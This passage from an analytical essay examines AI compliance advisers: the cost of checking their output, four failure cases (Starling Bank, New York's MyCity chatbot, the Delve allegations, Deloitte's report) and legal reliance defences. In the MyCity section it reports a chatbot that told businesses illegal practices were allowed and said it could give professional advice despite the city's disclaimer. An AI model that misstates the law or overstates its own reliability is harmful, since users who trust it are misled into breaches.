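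If he is right, the paradox helps explain why people don't check. A firm that verified everything would save no time, so a firm that reports large savings may be getting them by skipping checks. A manager who bought an AI adviser to halve the department's workload may be reluctant to accept this.

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the paradox with a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. An AI system produces the research with 25 citations, and the columnist supposes that checking them could take eight hours or more, or at least 19 minutes per citation. At ten minutes each, checking would take just over four hours and the lawyer would save nearly six. The columnist measured neither the research time nor the checking time. The comparison is also slightly biased against using AI, because a lawyer doing the research by hand would have to read the cases too.

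The effort of checking an answer depends on how easily someone can test it, which may have little to do with how long it took to produce. This weakens the paradox, which assumes that the effort of checking rises in step with the time saved. Finding a relevant provision can take a day, while confirming what it says takes minutes. A calculation can be just as easy to check. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes having language models suggest legal conclusions and software verify them against law written in a formal language. That could work for a bank's risk weights, but it would be much harder for a question such as whether a ranking "materially influences" a decision.

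*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes how lawyers who use AI to sort documents for litigation check samples of its output. If a system sorts 100,000 documents, reading 1,000 chosen at random takes a hundredth of the work and gives a good estimate of the error rate. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, objects that this doesn't transfer to legal writing, because a memo is not a sample from a fixed set of documents. That goes a little too far, since a firm with 500 answers to similar questions could review 50 of them to estimate how often the adviser is wrong, though it still wouldn't know which of the other 450 were wrong.

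Williams makes a better argument about omissions, which is that a memo gives no sign of the law it left out, so a reader can find the gap only by repeating the research. Yuvaraj's paradox is therefore roughly right about an answer such as "no other law applies to you", but mostly wrong about one such as "section 4 requires a notice".

Practitioners disagree about whether checking AI output takes more time than the AI saves. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how lawyers spend their time, though it offers none itself. It argues that lawyers have always checked the work of juniors and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. A reader replied that confirming that a case doesn't exist can take a long time, and that much of the work of checking is finding what the AI omitted.

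Some evidence from other kinds of work suggests that careful use of AI can improve the work without saving time. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a finding that language models helped law students draft documents faster, but drafting is only part of the job. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025), Hu, Yao and Lu interviewed 24 professionals in fields such as law, health care and finance. Some of them treated everything a model wrote as unverified, and one analyst said this wasn't improving efficiency but "just adding to my 'auditing' workload".

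Time saved is the wrong measure of an adviser's value to a small firm that would otherwise guess. With an adviser and a few quick checks, the firm may be better off even if it spends more time on compliance than before.

### Time pressure, responsibility and skill

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make pathology experts more likely to abandon a correct judgment for wrong AI advice, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched sides to agree with it 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments with AI.

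The study recorded only 38 harmful switches, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on their rate. Its participants also looked at the evidence whether or not they were in a hurry. An office manager short of time may never open the statute, so time pressure could matter more in compliance than it did in pathology.

People may follow unchecked advice because it is unclear who is responsible for checking it, though there is little direct evidence for this. An in-house lawyer told Hu and colleagues that the company had no formal policy on AI, so staff were working in a "gray area". In such a firm, the office manager might assume that the vendor had tested the adviser, while the vendor assumed that she would check its answers. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the uncertainty led anyone to check less.

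Clear responsibility may not be enough either. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-generated briefs because courts punish those who don't. This fits the formula, since a penalty raises L. Yet Williams describes a lawyer who filed documents containing hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. Williams blames the policy for not saying how much checking was enough, but the lawyer may simply have ignored it. Williams also cites a database of over 2,293 incidents involving AI hallucinations. These incidents show that penalties don't stop everyone, but measuring how well penalties work would also require the number of correct filings.

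Loss of skill is the most speculative of these explanations. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and doesn't show that anyone's ability declined. Blanchard and colleagues also mention "cognitive surrender", in which people let the AI judge whether its own work is good enough, but this comes from a theoretical framework.

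If skills do decline, the formula shows how the decline could reinforce itself. With a 4 per cent error rate and the other original figures, a review saves an expected €4,000 and is worth its €3,000 cost. If reviewers lose practice and their catch rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent, the saving drops to €2,000. It then becomes rational to stop reviewing, which gives them even less practice. Nobody has shown this happening in a compliance department. Researchers could look for it by having staff answer some questions without AI every year and comparing the change in their scores with that of similar staff who don't use AI.

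## What has happened when automated compliance failed?

Four real cases give some idea of how an organisation learns of its mistake and what the consequences are. The experiments on unchecked advice don't show this because they end when the participant decides. The cases concern sanctions checks at a British bank, a chatbot for small businesses in New York, an American start-up accused of faking evidence, and a consultancy's report on an Australian welfare system. Language models made the mistakes in only two of them, and the start-up case is an accusation of fraud.

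### Starling Bank

British banks must avoid prohibited dealings with people under financial sanctions, so they check their customers against a government register, the Consolidated List. Starling Bank, an app-based bank with about 3.6 million customers in 2023, used automated software for this. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the bank, from 20 July 2017 a wrong setting made the software check individual customers only against listed people who were British citizens or residents. Only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, or 1.3 per cent, fitted that description.

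Nothing in the notice suggests that a language model was involved. The software was closer to the fixed-rule kind, whose errors a person can find by reading the rules, yet this error lasted five and a half years. Starling had no formal method for testing the system, at launch or afterwards, and no record that anyone had tested it. It also did not record how many alerts the system raised.

Those figures would have been revealing. Between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023, the system raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers at all. When Starling corrected the setting and screened its 3.5 million active customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. At that rate, 1,000 customers should produce about 14 alerts. If alerts are independent, the chance of getting none is

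(1 − 1/73)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million. Real alerts are not fully independent, because one customer can trigger several, but seven months without any at a bank of that size was still a very strong sign of a fault. Without a figure to compare it with, though, a lack of alerts is easy to mistake for a lack of sanctioned customers.

The FCA had also warned Starling in a letter of 11 March 2021, nearly two years before the bank found the fault, that in practice it screened customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it. The FCA added that Starling accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to the UK without the authorities knowing, and had given little reason for accepting it. The notice calls the fault a misconfiguration, but the letter suggests it was partly a choice. Both could be true if managers had accepted a narrow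 check without knowing how narrow it was.

Starling's own compliance department found the fault during a full review of sanctions screening in January 2023. Within 11 days the bank had corrected and tested the setting, which fixed the check for every customer, and it finished rescreening them two weeks later. Payments took much longer. Starling had been screening them with a tool designed for customers, and its review of nearly 4 million past payments produced 795,712 alerts and lasted until September 2024.

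The known harm was small compared with the gap in Starling's sanctions check. The bank found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account, and it reported multiple potential breaches to the authorities. The FCA nevertheless said publicly that Starling had left the financial system "wide open to criminals". The FCA doesn't enforce sanctions itself. It penalised Starling for inadequate controls, so it didn't have to show that money had reached anyone on the sanctions list.

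The fine was £28,959,426, reduced from £40,959,426 because the bank settled early. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

The fine also covered a separate failure that software did not cause. Starling agreed in September 2021 not to open new accounts for high-risk customers, then opened 54,359 such accounts. A consultancy that Starling hired blamed senior managers, who lacked experience and had different ideas about who was in charge of the restriction. The engineers who had to change the bank's systems did not know about the restriction.

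### New York City's chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a language-model chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, its new website for public services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised that it would draw on "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages and help businesses avoid violations and fines.

Journalists tested New York City's AI chatbot for businesses about five months after its launch. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported the results that March. The full text is also available as HackerNoon's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). The chatbot said that a restaurant could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it. It also said that employers could take their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants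 who paid with housing vouchers. Both are illegal, with narrow exceptions. When the housing director of a legal aid organisation tried the chatbot, it told her that a landlord could lock a tenant out.

The chatbot once answered a reporter's question about vouchers correctly, but when ten of the outlet's staff each asked the same question, it gave all ten the wrong answer. A landlord who asked twice to check could easily have got the same wrong answer both times and taken the second as confirmation.

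City officials were in the best position to notice the chatbot's mistakes, since anyone who knew the law on cash could check by typing in the question. But the commissioner for small business services told a panel that month that the chatbot had "garnered trust". Business owners had less information. The page advised them to verify answers with the links provided, but the chatbot often gave none. At least one owner did notice mistakes and reported them to the head of a restaurant association.

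New York City left its chatbot online and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. A journalist then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it answered that it could (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024).

The city still had trouble measuring the chatbot's accuracy in 2025. Its technology office claimed that more than 95 per cent of answers were accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) criticized the office for dividing by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. Dividing by questions asked put accuracy in August 2025 between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. That range still relied on the office's records, which the auditors considered unreliable.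 The office's report for August recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors found some in their own tests.

The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that 71 per cent of the ratings were negative, while the office emphasised that only about 2.25 per cent of all responses received negative feedback. Both percentages describe the same 50 ratings, and neither is an error rate. Users are more likely to complain about a useless answer than about a wrong one they believe, so feedback probably misses the most dangerous mistakes.

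Many of the later failures were refusals, which are safer than wrongly telling a business that something illegal is allowed, but don't help it comply. The chatbot failed to answer 23 questions in one set of 48 that it should have answered. It told the auditors that it had no information on business waste disposal, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response.

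In January 2026, during a budget dispute, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), which also reports that a member of the mayor's transition team had read the original investigation. That investigation noted that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the chatbot's answers, and it is unclear whether any business broke the law because of them.

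### Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for compliance audits. Many of its clients wanted a SOC 2 report, which large companies often require from their software suppliers. SOC 2 is a form of assurance in which an independent accountant examines whether a company's claimed data security controls exist and work. Delve advertised that its AI would reduce the client's work from months to days.

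In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company of faking compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company's software gave clients ready-made evidence to accept with a click, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The writer also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without a genuine examination.

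The main evidence is a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same sentence about security scans in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its company.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not issue compliance reports. In a later announcement, it adds that it does not fake evidence and that independent, licensed audit firms issue the reports. In *Delve Sets the Record Straight on Anonymous Attacks*, the founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, defend policy templates as standard on every compliance platform.

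Templates are a good explanation for the identical sentence, but a worse one for identical test results. According to DeepDelver, 259 of the reports covered a period of observation, typically three months. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test four particular controls because nothing relevant had happened. No client had had a security incident, for example, or made a significant change to people's roles, or lost a customer. Suppose each client had just a 5 per cent chance of making a significant change to roles during the period. If the clients were independent, the chance that none of them did would be

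0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.000002,

or about two in a million. It is therefore much more likely that somebody wrote the result in advance.

However, the leaked files were drafts, which can contain standard text for an auditor to replace. The identical results are strong evidence of how Delve produced the drafts but weaker evidence of what the auditors eventually signed. Delve and its accuser both have an interest in the dispute, and neither account is a court finding.

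If the allegations are true, the clients could have noticed the problem first, because they knew whether their boards had met. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a prospective customer false answers. This differs from automation bias because the company had noticed the problem and had a commercial reason to ignore it. The audit firms could also have noticed, but the clients' customers had only the report to go on, and DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never opened it.

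A single report might have looked unremarkable. The repetition became obvious only after a leak let people compare hundreds of reports.

AI's role is also disputed. DeepDelver alleges that the product contained almost no AI apart from a chatbot that gave generic advice and a tool that answered questionnaires. On this account, most of the alleged fraud relied on ordinary templates, and the "AI" label mainly gave clients a reason to believe that compliance could take so little work.

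IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rival platforms. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, asked the company to leave, but this is weak evidence because Captain Compliance is itself a compliance vendor.

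### Deloitte's review in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review whether the system was working as intended. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The review Deloitte produced contained errors.

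Deloitte's final report of 4 July 2025 cited works that do not exist. A welfare academic noticed and told a journalist, who sent DEWR a list of errors on 22 August, according to letters and emails that DEWR released under freedom-of-information law. The list included two books supposedly by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also included a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. The journalist wrote that Deloitte had used the article to support a point about modular design that the article did not make. On 27 August the journalist wrote to DEWR again, this time about citations of court cases.

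Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte had trained its staff to check AI output against the sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

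Formatting a citation can introduce errors because completing it requires facts. Crawford had published blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books. A model formatting an incomplete reference as a book could have added a publisher and page numbers. This is a guess, but it would explain how a careful list of real sources could end up containing false ones. The footnotes looked normal, but anyone could have caught the false ones in a few minutes by searching for the books.

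Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That is plausible for the code analysis, which did not depend on books about administrative law. But Deloitte also had to correct its summary of the court case, which was part of the report's content. The original version of DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* listed a review of academic literature among its methods and cited one of the non-existent books as an example. Most readers can't inspect the code analysis, so they have reason to judge the work partly by its sources.

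Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the nature and cause of the errors, but DEWR replied that Deloitte had never told it that generative AI was the cause. DEWR asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, about 22 per cent of the contract price, and Deloitte agreed to repay it.

After an independent review under Deloitte's chief risk officer, DEWR published a corrected report on 3 October 2025. The corrections removed more than a dozen errors, according to Region. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a version with further corrections replaced it on 3 February 2026. The reviewers seem to have missed some errors even though they were specifically looking for them.

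### What the cases have in common

| Case | Did a language model make the mistake? | Was it an honest error? | Time before anyone exposed it | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling Bank | No sign of it | Mostly, though the bank had accepted some of the risk | 5½ years | Its own compliance department |
| MyCity | Yes | At first, but the city kept the chatbot online after learning of the errors | About 5 months | Journalists |
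| Delve (alleged) | Mostly not | No, if the allegations are true | Unknown | An anonymous client, using a leak |
| Deloitte | Yes | Yes, by its own account | 7 weeks | An academic and a journalist |

The two language-model failures were discovered fastest, probably because the public could see the output and check it against an independent source, such as a statute or a library catalogue. Starling's settings and the reports of Delve's clients were confidential. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that mistakes could last longer when an AI system advises a firm privately than when a chatbot advises the public.

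In each case, someone who saw only the output would have thought the system had worked. Starling's system raised no alerts, the chatbot's answers sounded confident, the draft audit reports listed no problems and Deloitte's footnotes were complete.

Problems sometimes persisted even after outsiders had described them to the organisation fairly precisely. Starling took about 22 months after the FCA's letter to identify the fault in its screening. New York's chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after journalists published their tests, although the city improved some of its answers.

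These cases can't show how common such failures are. The number of publicly known failures depends on how many organisations automate some of their compliance, what fraction of them have a serious failure, and what fraction of those failures becomes public. Four known failures could mean eight in total if half become public, or 400 if only 1 per cent do. Nobody knows the fraction that becomes public, and it is likely to be lowest for the quiet failures that matter most here. The four cases are also a selection of different kinds of failure, not a complete count.

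These cases also can't show whether people would have done better. Checking 3.5 million customers against 3,088 names requires about 10.8 billion comparisons, which would take one person more than 340 years at one per second, so Starling's realistic alternative was better-tested software. Its staff also failed when they had to enforce the restriction on high-risk accounts. In New York, nobody asked the city's human advisers the same questions, and they may also have given some wrong answers. Consultants made citation errors long before ChatGPT, though they probably cited fewer books that didn't exist, and dishonest auditors can sign false reports without software.

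In a fair comparison, experts would grade a random sample of compliance decisions made with and without AI, not knowing which were which. The comparison would also count the breaches that automation prevented, which a collection of publicised failures leaves out because they rarely make the news.

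## Does following an AI adviser excuse a breach?

A firm usually can't check its lawyer's advice, just as it can't check an AI's. Directors sign tax returns they could not have prepared, and the law often excuses them when their accountant was wrong. A firm that followed an AI compliance adviser could fairly ask why it should be treated differently.

Following an AI adviser probably doesn't excuse a breach under current law. American tax law has a well-developed reliance defence, in which a party claims it should be excused, or punished less, because it reasonably followed advice. Courts built that defence around human professionals and have mostly refused to extend it to tax software. Even a successful defence normally removes only the penalty, so the party still has to do what the rule required.

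### When is it reasonable to trust an expert?

John Hardwig defends trust in experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argues that if a client has good reason to believe that a lawyer has good reasons for a conclusion, then the client has good reason to accept it, even without seeing or understanding the lawyer's reasons. Hardwig mentions a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. A person who refused to depend on others in such cases would know less and be no more rational.

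The argument doesn't obviously extend to a language model, because the reasons in its answer may have had nothing to do with how the model produced that answer. But people trust thermometers, which give no reasons, because thermometers are reliable. So the office manager needs good reason to believe her adviser is reliable on questions like hers.

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. A novice can apply all five to an AI adviser, and can also consider whether the adviser has anything to lose by being wrong.

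In Goldman's example of a track record, a novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can see whether the sun goes dark on the predicted day. Compliance advice seldom gets such a test, because a firm in breach may not hear from a regulator for years. Even 20 confirmed correct answers in a row can't rule out an error rate of 10 per cent, since an adviser that is wrong 14 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of such a run (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 correct answers and no wrong ones.

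An AI adviser is easier to test than a lawyer, because anyone can give it 300 questions. Few clients have that much evidence about their lawyer. But the vendor can replace the model the next day, and the test results may not apply to the new one.

Credentials give a client more reason to rely on a lawyer than on an AI adviser. A lawyer has passed an examination and can lose the licence to practise, while an AI adviser generally has no licence. Passing the same examination would also be weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a person's. People who know the law well enough to pass can usually learn to interview a client, but even the best model in *DLawBench* missed many necessary follow-up questions.

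A second opinion helps only if it is independent of the first. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that their agreement adds nothing. Suppose the office manager thinks it equally likely that a law does or does not apply to her firm, and an adviser that is right 89 per cent of the time tells her that it doesn't. If an equally accurate and fully independent adviser agrees, the chance that they are right rises to

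0.89² / (0.89² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.985,

or 98.5 per cent. If the second adviser runs on the same model and always gives the same answer, the chance stays at 89 per cent. Two products with different names may fall anywhere between these figures.

Goldman thinks that novices who can't follow an argument may also judge two experts by noticing that one meets every objection and the other doesn't. Having an answer to every objection is weak evidence of a language model's expertise, because models nearly always produce a fluent reply. Asking the same question several times may reveal more. For NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, three people asked three chatbots the same seven tax questions. The chatbots got a lot right but gave inconsistent answers when asked again. If answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but a chatbot may also give the same wrong answer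 every time.

Finally, a lawyer who gives bad advice may lose clients, money or the right to practise, but a model has nothing to lose. Its vendor may suffer losses, but the one in the Ashurst partners' account sought to minimise them by refusing to underwrite its platform's output.

A specialised AI adviser that independent testers have examined on the relevant law could deserve more trust than a lawyer who rarely deals with that law. But a court will ask what the rule requires the authorities to prove, and that may not depend on which adviser was more likely to be right.

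### Strict liability, negligence and intent

Suppose the adviser tells the office manager that only Colorado law applies, and the firm then breaks an Illinois rule. The table shows how the advice could matter under three possible versions of that rule.

| Kind of rule | What the authorities must show | What the AI's advice can do for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The breach happened | Nothing about the breach, though it may lower the penalty |
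| Negligence | The firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have | Show that the firm took care, if relying on the advice was reasonable |
| Intent | The firm knew or meant something that the offence specifies | Show that the firm sincerely believed otherwise |

Under strict liability, a party is liable for a breach whether or not it was at fault, so it doesn't matter who or what caused the mistake. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a German case from May 2026 in which a cosmetic surgery clinic's website chatbot falsely described its two managing directors as specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. German law does not require fault for such an order against misleading advertising, so the chatbot's involvement did not excuse the clinic. The judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, also required the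 clinic to pay €260 plus interest and allows it to appeal. The case concerned what the clinic's chatbot told customers, not advice the clinic had followed, but a firm that published a false claim because an AI adviser had approved it could expect the same order.

Under a negligence rule, advice is evidence of care. Simmons & Simmons' *Tax penalties for "carelessness" and "deliberate inaccuracy"* describes a British case in which a tribunal set aside a carelessness penalty against Delphi, a taxpayer that had misread the law. Delphi's view was reasonable at the time, and professional advice and earlier cases supported it. Taking care doesn't always require expert advice. Tax Journal reports that in *Krason v HMRC* (2026), the tribunal rejected the tax authority's argument that a reasonable person would have obtained written advice. A small firm that asked an AI adviser could argue that it did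 more than some careful people do.

British law on late tax returns is stricter about relying on others. A taxpayer who relied on someone else to file has no reasonable excuse unless they also took reasonable care to avoid the failure. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Gerrit Wals v The Commissioners For HMRC* (2025), a man who had relied on a chartered accountant escaped only one of his penalties. Relying on a chatbot is therefore unlikely to be enough to excuse a late return.

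Bad advice is most likely to excuse a breach when the offence requires intent, because a sincere belief can negate intent even if it is careless. The US Supreme Court held in *Cheek v. United States* (1991) that a person who sincerely misunderstands a tax duty does not break it wilfully, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. Tax crimes are unusual in this respect, because most offences only require the defendant to know the facts. For those offences, ignorance of the law is no defence, even if it results from a chatbot's advice.

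A record of the advice can also hurt the firm. Krafton, a video game company, had agreed to pay up to $250 million more for a studio it had bought if the studio did well. It then dismissed the studio's three key executives and took control of its operations. In March 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026) that this breached the purchase agreement. According to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026), the court found that Krafton had "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations". *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) attributes the failure of Krafton's strategy to these conversations. This was a contract dispute, but such conversations would be just as useful to a regulator trying to prove intent.

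### Why the breach remains

Penalties and duties serve different purposes, so relying on advice can excuse a firm from a penalty while leaving the duty in place. The American penalty for an inaccurate tax return is usually 20 per cent of the unpaid tax. If bad advice leads a firm to underpay by $10,000, a successful reliance defence saves it the $2,000 penalty. It still owes the $10,000 and interest, because otherwise other taxpayers would be paying for its adviser's mistake. Likewise, if a hiring law entitles rejected applicants to an explanation, they should get one even if the employer had good reason to think it didn't owe them one.

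An Australian case shows that a penalty can be reduced rather than cancelled. Ahamed Munkayilar claimed A$15,492 in work-related deductions, including A$9,435 for a course that he had told his tax agent the government paid for. According to REB's *AAT reduces penalties for reckless claims based on incorrect tax agent advice*, the tribunal found the claims reckless but accepted that he had genuinely tried to meet his obligations. It cut his A$6,065 penalty by 85 per cent, leaving about A$910.

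### The American test for relying on a professional

*United States v. Boyle* (1985) separates advice that a client may rely on from work that the client must supervise. Robert Boyle was the executor of his mother's estate. His lawyer filed the estate's tax return about three months late because the office had left the deadline off its calendar. The Supreme Court upheld the late-filing penalty, reasoning that people don't need to be tax experts to know that returns have deadlines.

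But the Court took a different view of advice about what the law means. Most taxpayers can't spot a mistake in a professional's legal advice, it reasoned, and making them seek a second opinion would "nullify the very purpose of seeking the advice of a presumed expert". This is close to Yuvaraj's paradox about AI, in which checking the output uses up the time the AI saved. The Court let taxpayers rely on the advice without checking it, provided the adviser was a presumed expert.

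*Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000) turned this idea into a test. The dispute, as the opinion by Laro, in *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r*, explains, concerned benefit plans for medical practices. The doctors said they had relied on advice, but it came from insurance salesmen who profited from the plans, and they lost. To escape a penalty for an inaccurate return, a taxpayer who relied on advice must show three things, which the U.S. Tax Court's *Mills v. Comm'r* (2013) repeats:

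1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied on the adviser's judgment in good faith.

The advice also must not rest on unreasonable assumptions about the facts or the law. Suppose the furniture maker asks an AI adviser whether the cost of a new workshop is deductible, follows the answer and underpays its tax.

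**A competent professional.** The firm would probably fail this requirement. The Treasury's regulation defines advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer", and a language model is not a person. The firm could argue that the vendor is one, since tax law counts companies as persons and courts do accept advice from firms. In *George v. Commissioner* (2026), the Tax Court excused a couple from the disputed penalties because they had reasonably relied on alliantgroup, a large adviser on research tax credits, as Federal Tax Procedure (2026) explains. But alliantgroup sells tax advice, and an AI vendor whose terms say that its product gives none would be unlikely to qualify as a professional adviser.

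The adviser also has to know the relevant area. Journal of Accountancy reports that in a group of cases about plastics-recycling tax shelters, investors who relied on an adviser without expertise in that field still had to pay negligence penalties. The same reasoning would favour relying on a specialist tax product with good test results over a general chatbot.

Warnings make it harder for the user to argue that relying on the AI was reasonable. As Tax Stringer explains, a taxpayer can't reasonably rely on someone they know, or should know, lacks knowledge of the relevant tax law. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS (the American tax authority), warns the public in *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024, updated January 2026) that AI may not answer complex tax questions accurately. The small notice under a chatbot's answer may not change how people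 behave, but a lawyer could use it to show that the firm should have known not to rely on the answer.

**Full information.** The firm must have told the adviser the relevant facts. Suppose the office manager didn't mention that the firm had bought the workshop partly as a home for its owner. A good accountant would have asked about this, but an AI adviser might not, and the firm would then fail the test partly because its adviser didn't ask. On the other hand, a saved conversation with an AI shows exactly what she disclosed, whereas clients and accountants often remember their meetings differently.

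A saved conversation could prove that a firm followed the AI's advice, which would support a claim of good-faith reliance, or that an employee asked the same question five times and kept the answer they liked. Freeman Law's *IRS Tax Penalties and the Tax Professional Reliance Defense* says that taxpayers must also review a return and catch anything obviously wrong, given what they know about their own affairs. A firm couldn't claim good-faith reliance if the adviser's draft left out a bank account that the firm uses every day.

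A taxpayer who fails the test can still try to show reasonable cause in other ways. A court can also consider an honest misunderstanding that was reasonable given the taxpayer's experience and education. In one recent case, which Freeman Law summarises, a husband had to pay fraud penalties on joint returns that he had prepared. His wife escaped the lesser penalties against her because she had reasonable cause to rely on him, even though he was not a competent and honest tax professional. Relying on a well-tested AI system might also be reasonable, but courts are used to treating spouses differently from software, and the office manager would need to explain why her reliance was reasonable.

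She might do better to send the AI's answer to an accountant and rely on the accountant's advice. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) notes that courts have yet to decide whether relying on an accountant who uses AI counts. It probably should if the accountant reviews the answer, since clients have never been able to inspect how their accountants reach conclusions. It is less clear whether it should count if the accountant only forwards the answer.

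Lawyers already have a looser standard for their own use of AI. Williams explains that an American Bar Association ethics opinion lets them verify less when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis" for relying on a tool's results. Under a similar standard for clients, a firm's excuse would depend on what it knew about the adviser's accuracy, not on whether the adviser was a person. This would be difficult to apply because, according to Williams, nobody has collected enough evidence about how often legal AI tools fail, how badly, and how easily a reader can notice.

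### The tax-software cases

Taxpayers blamed software for their mistakes long before they had chatbots. The Tax Court's standard answer comes from *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), which held that tax software is only as good as the information entered into it. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), a couple compared themselves with Timothy Geithner, then the Treasury Secretary, who had also made mistakes on his taxes while using TurboTax, but the court held that misusing software, even accidentally, is no defence to the penalty. *Reliance on tax software does not let taxpayer off the hook* (Smalley, 2017) discusses a later ruling with the same outcome.

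*Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011) is the exception. A husband using tax software failed to enter some of his wife's income from an unfamiliar form. The court waived the penalty because it accepted that he had made an isolated mistake while trying to get the return right. It excused a data-entry error rather than reliance on the software's legal judgment. Other courts also can't treat the decision as precedent, because the case was heard under a simplified procedure for small disputes.

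A 2025 Tax Court ruling is slightly more favorable to companies that rely on software. Dealers Auto Auction, which had to report cash payments above $10,000 to the IRS, blamed its software for reporting failures. Gray Reed explains that the court rejected the IRS's "blanket assertion" that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause. The company still lost. Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* points out that nobody had shown that the employees entered the information correctly, and that the company noticed the failures only when the IRS began its examination.

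These cases fit fixed-rule software better than language models. If a program applies the same written rule every time, a wrong result usually means the user entered something wrong. A language model can misstate the law even when given every relevant fact. That weakens the reasoning in *Bunney*, since bad input no longer explains the error. But it also gives a court a new reason to refuse the excuse, because a tool known to produce false statements of law needs more checking than a calculator does. A firm hoping to rely on the limited possibility of an excuse left by *Dealers Auto Auction* would at least need to save its exact question and the full answer.

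### Rulings on AI in 2025 and 2026

Courts have often discussed AI since 2025, but mostly in relation to people who used it to argue their cases after the alleged breach. These rulings don't decide whether following AI advice excuses the breach itself, but they show what judges expect of people who can't assess legal advice.

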